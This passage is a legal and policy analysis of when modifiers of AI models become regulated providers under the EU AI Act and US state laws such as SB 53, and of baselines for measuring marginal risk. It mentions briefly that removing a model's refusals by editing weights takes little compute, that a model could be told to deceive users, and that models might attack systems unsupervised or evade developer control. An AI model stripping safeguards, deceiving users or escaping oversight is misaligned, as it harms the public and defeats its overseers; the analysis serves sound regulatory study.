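The Commission made the main threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would catch a modest change to a large model but miss a thorough reworking of a small one. The Commission argues that a modification this large should bring duties because regulators and the companies building on the model may need to know what changed, and because the modifier has probably used enough new data to warrant a copyright policy and a public summary. For systemic-risk models, it adds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the risk. It acknowledges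 that few modifications may currently be this large, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

A modifier whose changes are large enough to create a new model usually has to account only for those changes, but if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission. These duties apply even if every danger was already in the original model, because the presumption is based on capabilities carrying over from it. The Commission's FAQ could mislead modifiers because it describes their duties as limited to documenting the modification and doesn't mention that systemic-risk models are treated differently.

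### The security-testing firm

The invented firm fine-tuned a base model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. The threshold is a third of that, or about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The firm used 2 × 10²³ FLOP, 1% of the base model's training compute, and would have to do about 33 times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold. If the developer hadn't disclosed the base model's training compute and the firm couldn't estimate it, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would apply, which is still about 17 times what the firm used.

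The firm is therefore very unlikely to become a provider, but its low compute figure doesn't quite settle the question, because the underlying test is whether the model changed significantly. An official could point to the word "indicative" and to the rise in first-attempt success from 10% to 50%. The firm could answer that the base model already reached 55% when given a hundred attempts. An inheritance claim could be decisive only at this stage of the EU analysis, since a modifier that hasn't significantly changed the model doesn't become a provider. However, the Commission offers no measure of significant change apart from compute, so neither side would know whether to compare success rates over one attempt or a hundred.

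### Cursor's Composer 2

Composer 2 is an example of a modified model that crosses the threshold. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, released it as its own model in March 2026. The same day, an X user posted a screenshot suggesting that it ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In a post quoted in techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed this and wrote that only about a quarter of the compute "spent on the final model" came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training.

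The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the same fraction as a share of pre-training, but Robinson was describing all the compute. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation for Cursor's model. It described Cursor's contribution as continued pre-training and "high-compute RL training" (reinforcement learning).

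If Robinson is right that the base supplied a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original training. That is roughly nine times the Commission's threshold of one third, at which the modifier's own share would be a quarter of the total. Cursor says that the successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same version of Kimi and that 85% of its compute went into additional training. That is between five and six times the base's share, so Composer 2.5 exceeds the threshold by even more.

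Robinson's estimate was a round number in a social media post, and he didn't say what he had counted. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It doesn't say whether that includes the many attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of compute. Still, Composer 2 would fall to the threshold only if about eight-ninths of Cursor's training compute were excluded.

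Cursor is therefore probably the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, assuming that it offers the model there and that the model is general-purpose. Composer 2 may not count as general-purpose, because it specialises in code and these rules exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. Hacker and Holweg report that the Commission's AI Office at first gave coding models as an example of narrow ones. They disagreed, because a model that writes code for banks, hospitals and weapons makers can cause harm in all those fields. The final guidelines treat code as a kind of text and don't list coding models among their examples of excluded models.

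As a provider, Cursor would have to publish a summary of the data it added. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes further pre-training on a large code dataset, then reinforcement learning in a simulated version of Cursor's product, but lists the added data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

Whether Cursor would also have the systemic-risk duties depends on figures that Robinson didn't give. It would have them if Kimi K2.5 is itself a systemic-risk model. It might have them even if Kimi K2.5 isn't, because the Commission's count of a model's compute includes the compute used to train any existing weights that the developer starts from. If the base supplied a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, Composer 2 passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as long as Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. For Composer 2.5, where the base's share is 15%, the figure is 1.5 × 10²⁴.

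Robinson gave the compute figure to explain why Composer 2's test results were "very different" from Kimi's. Critics had accused Cursor of presenting someone else's work as its own, so it had good reason to stress what it had added. If a regulator later asked about a dangerous capability, Cursor would have reason to play down what it had added, and would have to explain Robinson's post. But the post is weak evidence about any particular capability, because compute measures how much training a company did, not what the model learned from it. The published scores don't help much either. According to The Decoder, Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal coding test against 44.2 for Composer 1.5, but isolating what Cursor added requires a comparison with Kimi K2.5.

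### What a compute test misses

The most serious objection to the one-third test is that dangerous changes can require little compute. Hacker and Holweg point to research in which a small amount of fine-tuning made a model's behaviour much worse in ways its developers hadn't expected. Editing a model's weights to disable its refusals also takes very little compute. Other changes, such as connecting a model to a collection of sensitive nuclear documents or instructing it to deceive its users, need no training. Sun, Parker and colleagues add in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) that it is often unclear whether a company has modified the model or only the system around it, because laws and standards rarely define the boundary.

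The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability. Its argument about foreseeability seems weaker than its argument from simplicity. Saying that an original provider can't foresee the effects of a modification above one third implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's own research service. They know of no technique for bounding how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

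Distillation is another gap because training on a stronger model's worked solutions can give a model abilities that its base lacked, as the previous section described. The Commission counts the compute used to generate those solutions if they aren't public, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. A modifier can therefore acquire capabilities that took much more compute to develop than it reports. Hacker and Holweg would presume that a model distilled from one above the threshold has the same capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise.

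The test can also err in the opposite direction, by making a company a provider when its changes don't make the model any more dangerous. For example, a company might spend heavily on teaching a model several minority languages. If the base model was a systemic-risk model, the company would owe the full set of systemic-risk duties.

The one-third threshold is also unclear when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose that five companies do so, each adding 30% to the compute already in the version it received. The final model embodies about 3.7 times as much compute as the starting model (1.3⁵). The Commission doesn't say whether "the original model" means the version a company received or the one at the start of the chain. If it means the version received, no company crosses the threshold. If it means the starting model, every company except the first crosses it, since the second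 company's addition already equals 39% of the starting model's compute (0.3 × 1.3) and later additions are larger. The Commission also doesn't say whether a single modifier must add up the compute from its own successive rounds, although an original developer clearly must.

Where the original compute is secret, the fallback thresholds are usually much stricter than those based on the actual figure. If an ordinary general-purpose model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this can use up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP before it becomes a provider. A modifier that doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it reaches its limit at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, one-sixtieth as much. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out the original compute, but the original developer has no matching reason to tell them. The Commission also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30% either way, so a company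 that believes it used 30% of the original compute may really have used anything from 23% to 43%, even if its count of its own compute is exact.

The Commission has described the test in two ways. Its guidelines treat one third as an indicative criterion and call for each case to be assessed individually. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that other factors could also make a change significant enough. The Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one third, which reads like a firm rule, but it also says that cases need individual assessment. Because the guidelines are also the fuller and more considered text, a cautious company should assume that a low figure gives strong but not complete protection. In practice, the Commission seems unlikely to pursue companies far below the threshold, because it presents the high threshold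 as a way to spare most of them.

### Comparing behaviour directly

An alternative is to test whether the modified model behaves differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues worked out how to do this in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study is independent advice, not Commission policy.

Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile, which is a set of scores for how difficult a task it can handle in each of four broad areas. Sun and colleagues list these as attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The distance between the original and altered models is the sum of the changes in the scores:

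d = Σ |original score − altered score|

Suppose one company raises a model's reasoning score by one point, and a second company then raises its comprehension score by one point. Each company has moved the model by 1, so the final version is 2 away from the original if the changes are added up. A regulator that looked only at the largest single change would still measure a distance of 1. Adding up the changes can therefore account for successive modifications, as long as later changes don't reverse earlier ones.

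A broad profile is badly suited to finding a narrow danger. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the method suits a regulator that wants to know whether behaviour has changed across many tasks, but not one concerned with improvement at a few specific ones. The security-testing firm could have made its model five times as likely to exploit a software flaw in one attempt while barely changing any of the four scores. The profile would help to decide whether the firm had made a new general-purpose model, which is the question the study addresses, but it would be little help in deciding whether the modified model was more dangerous.

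Their other direct method compares the two models' answers question by question, usually on multiple-choice tests. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A base model might score 50% on a test with four options per question, and the modified model 70%. If the two were unrelated, they would both be right on 35% of questions (0.5 × 0.7). They would both be wrong on 15%, and would pick the same one of the three wrong answers in a third of those cases, or 5% of the total. Expected agreement is therefore 40%. If the models agree on 70% of questions, κ is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5. κ would be 1 for two identical models that were always certain of their answers, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The full version of κ uses the probability each model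 gives to every option, not just its final choice.

A regulator could use this method to detect narrow changes by asking questions about cybersecurity or virology. But the result depends heavily on the questions chosen. The method also measures how much a model's answers have changed, not whether the model has become more dangerous, so a model that swapped one set of wrong answers for another would look new.

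Both methods take far more work than counting compute, because the modifier needs access to the original model and must test both versions. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the burden moderate and point out that a company could reuse its capability profile to show whether its model is general-purpose. But even moderate testing is a lot for a small firm to do just to learn whether the law applies to it. They therefore consider proxies that are easier to measure, including the money or compute spent, the amount and variety of the data, and the number of parameters changed. Experiments on each common way of modifying a model would first have to show that these proxies predict changes in behaviour. The same compute can change a model much more with one technique than with another, and adding a skill is much harder than removing one.

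They set no threshold for any of these measures and regard choosing one as a policy decision. Without a threshold, the behavioural approach can be used to measure how much a model has changed, but not to determine whether its modifier has become a provider.

### Adding a risk check

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third test but also require every company that modifies a model to carry out "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong as a result. If the scan showed a major new or increased risk, the company would become a provider however little compute it had used. Hacker and Holweg accept that one third is a high threshold, but argue that the scan would catch risky modifications that fall below it.

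Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would pass the scan, and fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data normally would too. Fine-tuning on hate speech would fail, as would, probably, connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files. Someone who disabled a model's refusals by changing its weights would typically become a provider. Hacker and Holweg would also give a modifier the systemic-risk duties only if its change affected systemic risk. Otherwise, it would have only the general duties of a provider. That is fairer to the company that spends heavily on minority languages than the Commission's approach, under which the duties depend on the base model's tier.

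Their test would also give the inheritance claim a proper role, because it depends on how much risk the modification added. They recommend testing the base and modified models together, which would produce the evidence needed. The security-testing firm would have to explain why a model that succeeds five times as often on the first attempt isn't a major increase in risk. If it failed to do so, it would probably have to meet the full systemic-risk duties despite using only 1% of the original compute.

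A scan gives a less certain answer than a ratio, which a company can calculate in an afternoon. Two sensible reviewers may disagree about whether a risk is "major", and the company that modified the model would make that judgment itself. Every company that fine-tunes a model would have to do a scan, including the great majority whose changes are harmless. Hacker and Holweg considered a stricter rule, under which any fine-tuning would count as substantial until thorough testing showed otherwise, but rejected it because many modifiers lack the means to do such testing. They describe their scan as a moderate burden by comparison, and want its result to decide who counts as the manufacturer in product liability law as well.

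On balance, their test is better for dangerous capabilities because it checks for them, which the Commission's test does not. The Commission's test is easier to apply and probably gives the right answer for most of the many thousands of fine-tuned models that nobody would think dangerous. Scanning only after certain kinds of change, such as removing refusals or training on cyberattack or biological data, might get most of the benefit at less cost, though someone would have to keep the list of changes current.

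### High-risk systems follow a different rule

The Act defines a "substantial modification" only for high-risk AI *systems*, such as software that screens job applicants. It means a change after the system goes on sale that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The definition doesn't depend on compute. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that runs a few candidates through ChatGPT. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting a general tool to a high-risk use, even though it hasn't modified the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the definition doesn't fit general-purpose models well, because they have no single intended purpose to change. A modifier can therefore be far below the one-third compute threshold and still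 have provider duties for the system it sells, but those duties concern the system's use, not the dangerous capabilities of the model inside it.

### Older models and the start of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission considers a model to be the same model throughout its lifecycle, including after updates, so a developer whose model was on the EU market in July 2025 can keep improving it under the later deadline. This is the closest the EU rules come to an exemption for something that existed before, but it is temporary and depends on when the model entered the market rather than on its capabilities.

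A company that modifies an older model probably doesn't get the extra time. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights 01.08.2025* (2025) reads the guidelines as applying at once to a third party that significantly changes an older model on or after 2 August 2025, although the Commission seems to have avoided expressly calling the result a new model. Two companies could therefore make similar changes to the same older model and face deadlines two years apart.

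The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for anyone to challenge the one-third test. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When Composer 2 came out in March 2026, a provider's duties already applied to new models, but the Commission couldn't yet fine providers for breaching them.

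## Do US state laws excuse a risk that other models already pose?

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, excuses a risk when the dangerous information is already public, but not when the only other source is another AI model. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start in January 2027. SB 53 leaves a developer two other ways to argue that other models already pose the risk, through the law's phrase "materially contribute" or through the developer's own safety framework.

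### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it therefore has a frontier model, even if the update added nothing dangerous.

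It is less clear how the law treats a company that modifies someone else's model. A frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The natural reading is that the company must use that much itself. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train. The total is well over the threshold, but the company's own share is only 2% of the threshold. An official could answer that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original run. But then anyone who lightly fine-tuned a frontier model would be a frontier developer, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

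The invented security-testing firm's base model and fine-tuning used a total of 2.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of SB 53's threshold. So neither the firm nor the base model's developer has duties under the law for that model.

Rivals' releases do not currently affect the threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it still applies to models at the frontier. If the legislature raised the threshold as the leading models grew, the law could stop covering an older model because others had overtaken it, as can happen under the European Commission's approach.

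### Reports on new and modified models

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer, one with group revenue over $500 million in the previous year, must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also publish and follow a safety framework.

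SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether an update qualifies. A developer could apply the inheritance claim here by counting an update only if it adds a dangerous capability. It could then publish no report on an update that makes an existing capability five times as reliable. Once a report is due, however, its summaries must cover the assessed risks of the whole model, including those that an earlier version already posed.

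### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its release of one, will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of these things:

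- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The statute requires both the scale of harm and one of the kinds of behaviour, but Wharton's *SB 53*, an overview for businesses, lists them as if any one were enough.

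The definition excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the information is also "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model". Counsel Stack reproduces this wording from the codified law.

The exclusion applies if a model states a property of a nerve agent that standard chemistry textbooks also give. It's harder to apply when a model gathers facts from forty papers, turns them into a working procedure and corrects the user's mistakes, because no public source contains anything like that procedure, even though every fact in it is public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill passed, gives a similar example. A search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, whereas a frontier model can synthesise that information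 and guide the user through making one. A developer that relies on the exclusion should therefore compare whole answers with public sources, since checking each fact separately would miss what the model added.

Suppose that no book, paper or website contains a piece of information, but a rival's chatbot gives it to anyone who asks. SB 53's exclusion doesn't apply, because the chatbot runs on a foundation model. This is true even if the rival's model is small, old or free, or if the other model is the developer's own previous release. Under the text of SB 53, then, the availability of information from another model doesn't excuse the risk of providing it.

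The wording of the exclusion leaves two gaps. First, a user might post a chatbot's answer on a website. Under a literal reading, the website is a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could rely on an answer that its own model produced. A court that looked to the purpose of the exclusion might instead treat the model as the source. Second, SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A specialised public tool that only designs proteins probably isn't one, so a developer could point to information that people can get from it.

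If a model breaks into a power company's network and shuts it down without human supervision, the exclusion doesn't apply, because it covers only information and an attack is conduct. This is true even if the developer shows that the methods are public or that other models could have done the same.

If a person directs every step and the model only supplies advice and code, the attack has human oversight and falls outside the definition. That probably describes what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, so Anthropic wouldn't have needed its availability claim under SB 53 unless the results suggested that the model could also attack unsupervised. SB 53 doesn't explain how much oversight is "meaningful", so it's unclear whether the definition covers attacks in which a person gives one instruction and the model works alone for hours.

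### Can a model that adds nothing "materially contribute"?

A developer could argue that if other models would give an attacker the same help, its own model makes no difference and so doesn't "materially contribute" to the harm. SB 53 doesn't define that phrase. It could mean that the attacker would have failed, or done less damage, without the model. Or it could mean that the model played a significant part in the harm, whatever the attacker might have used instead.

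Considering the part the model played fits the statute better than asking whether another model could have replaced it. If a replaceable model could never materially contribute, the legislature would have had little need for a separate exclusion for information found in books, since a model that repeats a book is also replaceable. The developer's argument would also bring rival models back into the comparison, even though the exclusion rules them out.

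SB 53 uses the same phrase in another exclusion, which covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Suppose an attacker plans an attack with one model and uses a second only to translate a manual. The second model's developer can argue that translation was a minor part of the attack. That argument depends on what the model did, so it would be just as strong if no other translator existed.

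The developer's best evidence is the bill's history. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted advice from the governor's expert working group that policymakers should focus on marginal risk, and presented the definition of catastrophic risk as a way of doing so. That supports reading "materially contribute" as referring to added risk. However, the working group's baseline was "prior technologies", and its example was search engines. A model that only equals its strongest rivals may still add a great deal of risk compared with a search engine. The history therefore supports not counting what people could do before foundation models existed, which is roughly what the information exclusion already does.

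Even if a court accepted this argument, perhaps by borrowing from the law on harms with several causes, the argument would work only while the other models remained available. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and they stayed off for more than two weeks. During that time, a developer that had relied on either model as its comparison could not have made the argument without finding another model to cite.

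### Writing the defence into a safety framework

A developer is more likely to find an excuse in its own framework. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't set any thresholds. A developer could write a framework under which a capability needs lighter safeguards, or doesn't cross a threshold at all, when other available models already have it. Some developers' frameworks already allow for what rivals release. Because AGORA's text requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, a company that followed such a clause could say it was doing what the law required.

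A regulator could object that the framework must address catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and that a clause that excludes every capability a rival model also has leaves out part of that risk. This objection is reasonable but uncertain, because the law requires the developer to describe its approach but doesn't expressly require the approach to be good.

Other provisions make the clause harder to abuse. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly add an availability clause after a rival's launch. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that says "other models can already do this" without testing any would risk breaking that rule, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Wharton puts the maximum penalty at $1 million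 per violation, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

The clause also can't change the duty to report incidents, which depends on the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. If a model contributes to the kind of disaster SB 53 covers, the developer has 15 days to report it, even if the developer had dismissed the capability as commonplace in its framework.

### How the exclusion became narrower

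The exclusion grew out of a broader one in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing "covered models", those above the bill's compute and cost thresholds, if the models posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. A draft from early June 2024 counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

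That test applied to conduct as well as information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) objected that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have used a knife instead. The bill's author and sponsors said they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee narrowed the exemption to public information. It admitted that the new wording didn't address online information that came from another advanced AI, and SB 53 has the same gap.

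The June draft also had a "limited duty exemption" for a model whose developer could give reasonable assurance that it had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to one. An early version extended the exemption to models no more capable than one that was already exempt. The availability claim also compares one model with another, but it relies on other models being just as dangerous, while this exemption relied on a model that someone had judged safe.

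The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the limited duty exemption. The exemption would have required developers to judge a model before training it, which the California Chamber of Commerce called a "catch-22". The committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some models completely from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky.

The final text of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047*, 2024) restricted the sources a developer could cite, and SB 53 restricted them further.

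| Version | What it excused | Sources that didn't count |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early June 2024 | Any harm that would be about as easy to cause anyway | Covered models, unless exempt |
| SB 1047, committee amendments | Harm from publicly accessible information | None named |
| SB 1047, as passed | Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find | Covered models and their derivatives |
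| SB 53 | Risk from information that is public in a substantially similar form | All foundation models |

Suppose a small free model, independently trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, is the only other source of some dangerous fact. SB 1047 as passed would have let the developer of a much larger model cite it, because the small model was too small to be covered, but SB 53 does not. SB 53 is more permissive in one respect. It dropped the reference to an ordinary person, so a developer may be able to cite a public source that only specialists would know how to find. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's exclusion was one of several late changes meant to address opponents' concerns. It is in most ways narrower than the exclusion in SB 1047, which opponents had defeated a year earlier.

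### Copies and fine-tuned versions under SB 1047

SB 1047 dealt with inherited capabilities more directly than SB 53 does. The June draft exempted "derivative" models from most of its requirements. An unmodified copy, which would have the same dangerous capabilities as the original, counted as a derivative even if the original developer had made it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a developer could therefore copy its model to another machine and claim the exemption.

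The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. The version that passed defined derivatives to include copies without safeguards and copies combined with other software, and required developers to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The original developer would have had to consider what others might bring out of its model, including latent capabilities.

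Under the bill, a company that did enough fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new covered model. The June draft set the threshold at 25% of the original training compute, close to the EU's one third. The committee replaced it with a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the final bill added a minimum cost of $10 million. The fixed threshold is 30% of the original compute for a base model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP but 3% for one trained with 10²⁷, so more companies would have become developers as base models grew.

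SB 53 sets no fine-tuning threshold and doesn't mention derivatives, but it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify. If a developer can foresee that people will remove the refusals from its open-weight model, the resulting risk may belong in the developer's own risk assessment.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the law uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's, counts later fine-tuning toward it, and requires a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, below the $10 million and $30 million Wharton listed for the earlier version. New York also allows only 72 hours to report a serious incident.

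Despite these similarities, whether the availability claim would succeed in New York depends on how the state's law defines catastrophic risk. A small difference in wording could matter, as the change from "covered model" to "foundation model" did in California. A developer would need to compare the two states' definitions before using the same argument in both.

Illinois SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to SB 53, with independent safety audits added. California dropped a planned audit requirement before passing SB 53. If the Illinois audits examine how a developer applied its framework, an auditor could ask for the tests behind any claim that rival models have the same capability.

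Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to accepting the inheritance claim, though it covered discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, not catastrophic risk. It defined a substantial modification as a deliberate change that created a *new* reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool already rejected some qualified applicants for taking career breaks, and a company's changes made it reject four times as many. The company could argue that it hadn't substantially modified the tool, because the risk was greater but not new. In the security-testing firm's case, the same wording would favour a model whose success rate rose from 10% to 50% over one that gained a weak but new ability.

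No court will now decide what "new" meant in that definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The 2024 duties had been due to start at the end of June.

### Federal attempts to override state law

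As of early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the Californian, New York or Illinois laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. According to Broadband Breakfast, the privacy group EPIC disputes that the president or the commission has the power to do this.

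Lawsuits remain possible. In autumn 2026 the Justice Department merged its AI task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new task force has taken over the old one's open matters. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says it will also coordinate the department's civil litigation on AI. Developers still have to comply with SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

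SB 53 lets a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if California's Office of Emergency Services has designated a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter rules. This option doesn't extend to frameworks or transparency reports.

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would restrict what states can require of developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. If Congress passed that version with a broader exclusion that let developers cite rival models, California could argue that its narrower exclusion was stricter and should survive. Under the original version, the federal definition could instead govern the reports that developers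 publish.

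## Against which baseline should added risk be measured?

A fixed baseline is better for judging whether a model is dangerous, because a baseline that moves with the market can hide a large rise in risk. A moving baseline is still useful for deciding whether a safeguard does any good today. Several developers use both in their safety frameworks, often without making clear which one applies.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explain why developers often measure marginal risk (the difference from a baseline) instead of absolute risk (the total). Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability, but a comparison between two models can still mean something. (Sophie Williams was also the first author of *On Regulating Downstream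 AI Developers*.)

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, argue similarly that when an organisation wants to replace an existing process with an AI system and nobody can say how often either errs, it can at least compare the two. But the old process stops when the AI system takes over, whereas a new AI model usually joins others that stay in use. Finding that a new model is no worse than existing ones is therefore less reassuring than finding the same of a replacement.

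### One test result, five baselines

Suppose a developer recruits volunteers with no hacking experience and gives them a set of attack tasks in a closed test network. With help from the developer's new model, they complete 25% of the tasks. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the measured added risk depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Tasks completed | Difference made by the new model |
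|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with a search engine and no AI | 2% | +23 points |
| Volunteers with the best models of 2023 | 4% | +21 points |
| Volunteers with the developer's previous model | 18% | +7 points |
| Volunteers with the best competing model | 24% | +1 point |
| Experts working without AI | 40% | −15 points |

All five comparisons are accurate, but a rule that let a model add at most 5 points would block the release under the first three baselines and allow it under the other two.

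Comparing a model with experts measures its skill more than its risk. A model that does worse than an expert can still be dangerous if experts are scarce and mostly unwilling to help criminals, while anyone can use the model. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a good way to find out what an update changed. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. But this comparison provides little evidence about whether the predecessor was acceptable.

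### Before AI or after it

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the invented test, a developer would report an increase of more than 20 points with a pre-AI baseline and 1 point with a post-AI baseline.

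Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used. A reader who sees "no significant added risk" in a company's report may therefore not know whether the model is harmless or about as risky as other models. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptable.

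The label "pre-AI" is a little loose, since capable chatbots were already on sale in 2023, but it is more important that the date stays fixed.

An availability claim depends on a post-AI baseline. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June 2026 by pointing to GPT-5.5 and other current models, it compared the reported outputs with what was available that month. The outputs could have added much more to what people could do in 2023. California's SB 53 comes closer to a pre-AI baseline, because a developer can cite public information only from sources other than foundation models. But that baseline changes over time, since textbooks and websites published after 2023 also count.

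The main objections to a fixed baseline come from the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sets them out in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A developer that holds itself to a 2023 standard could fall behind rivals that don't, and might be unable to keep doing so without industry-wide or international standards. A fixed baseline also doesn't account for changes in threats that are unrelated to AI.

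The comparison gets harder to run each year because companies withdraw old models, and by 2030 it will be difficult to find volunteers who work as people did in 2023. A developer could reuse results from 2023 only if it kept the same tasks, and newer models might solve nearly all of those.

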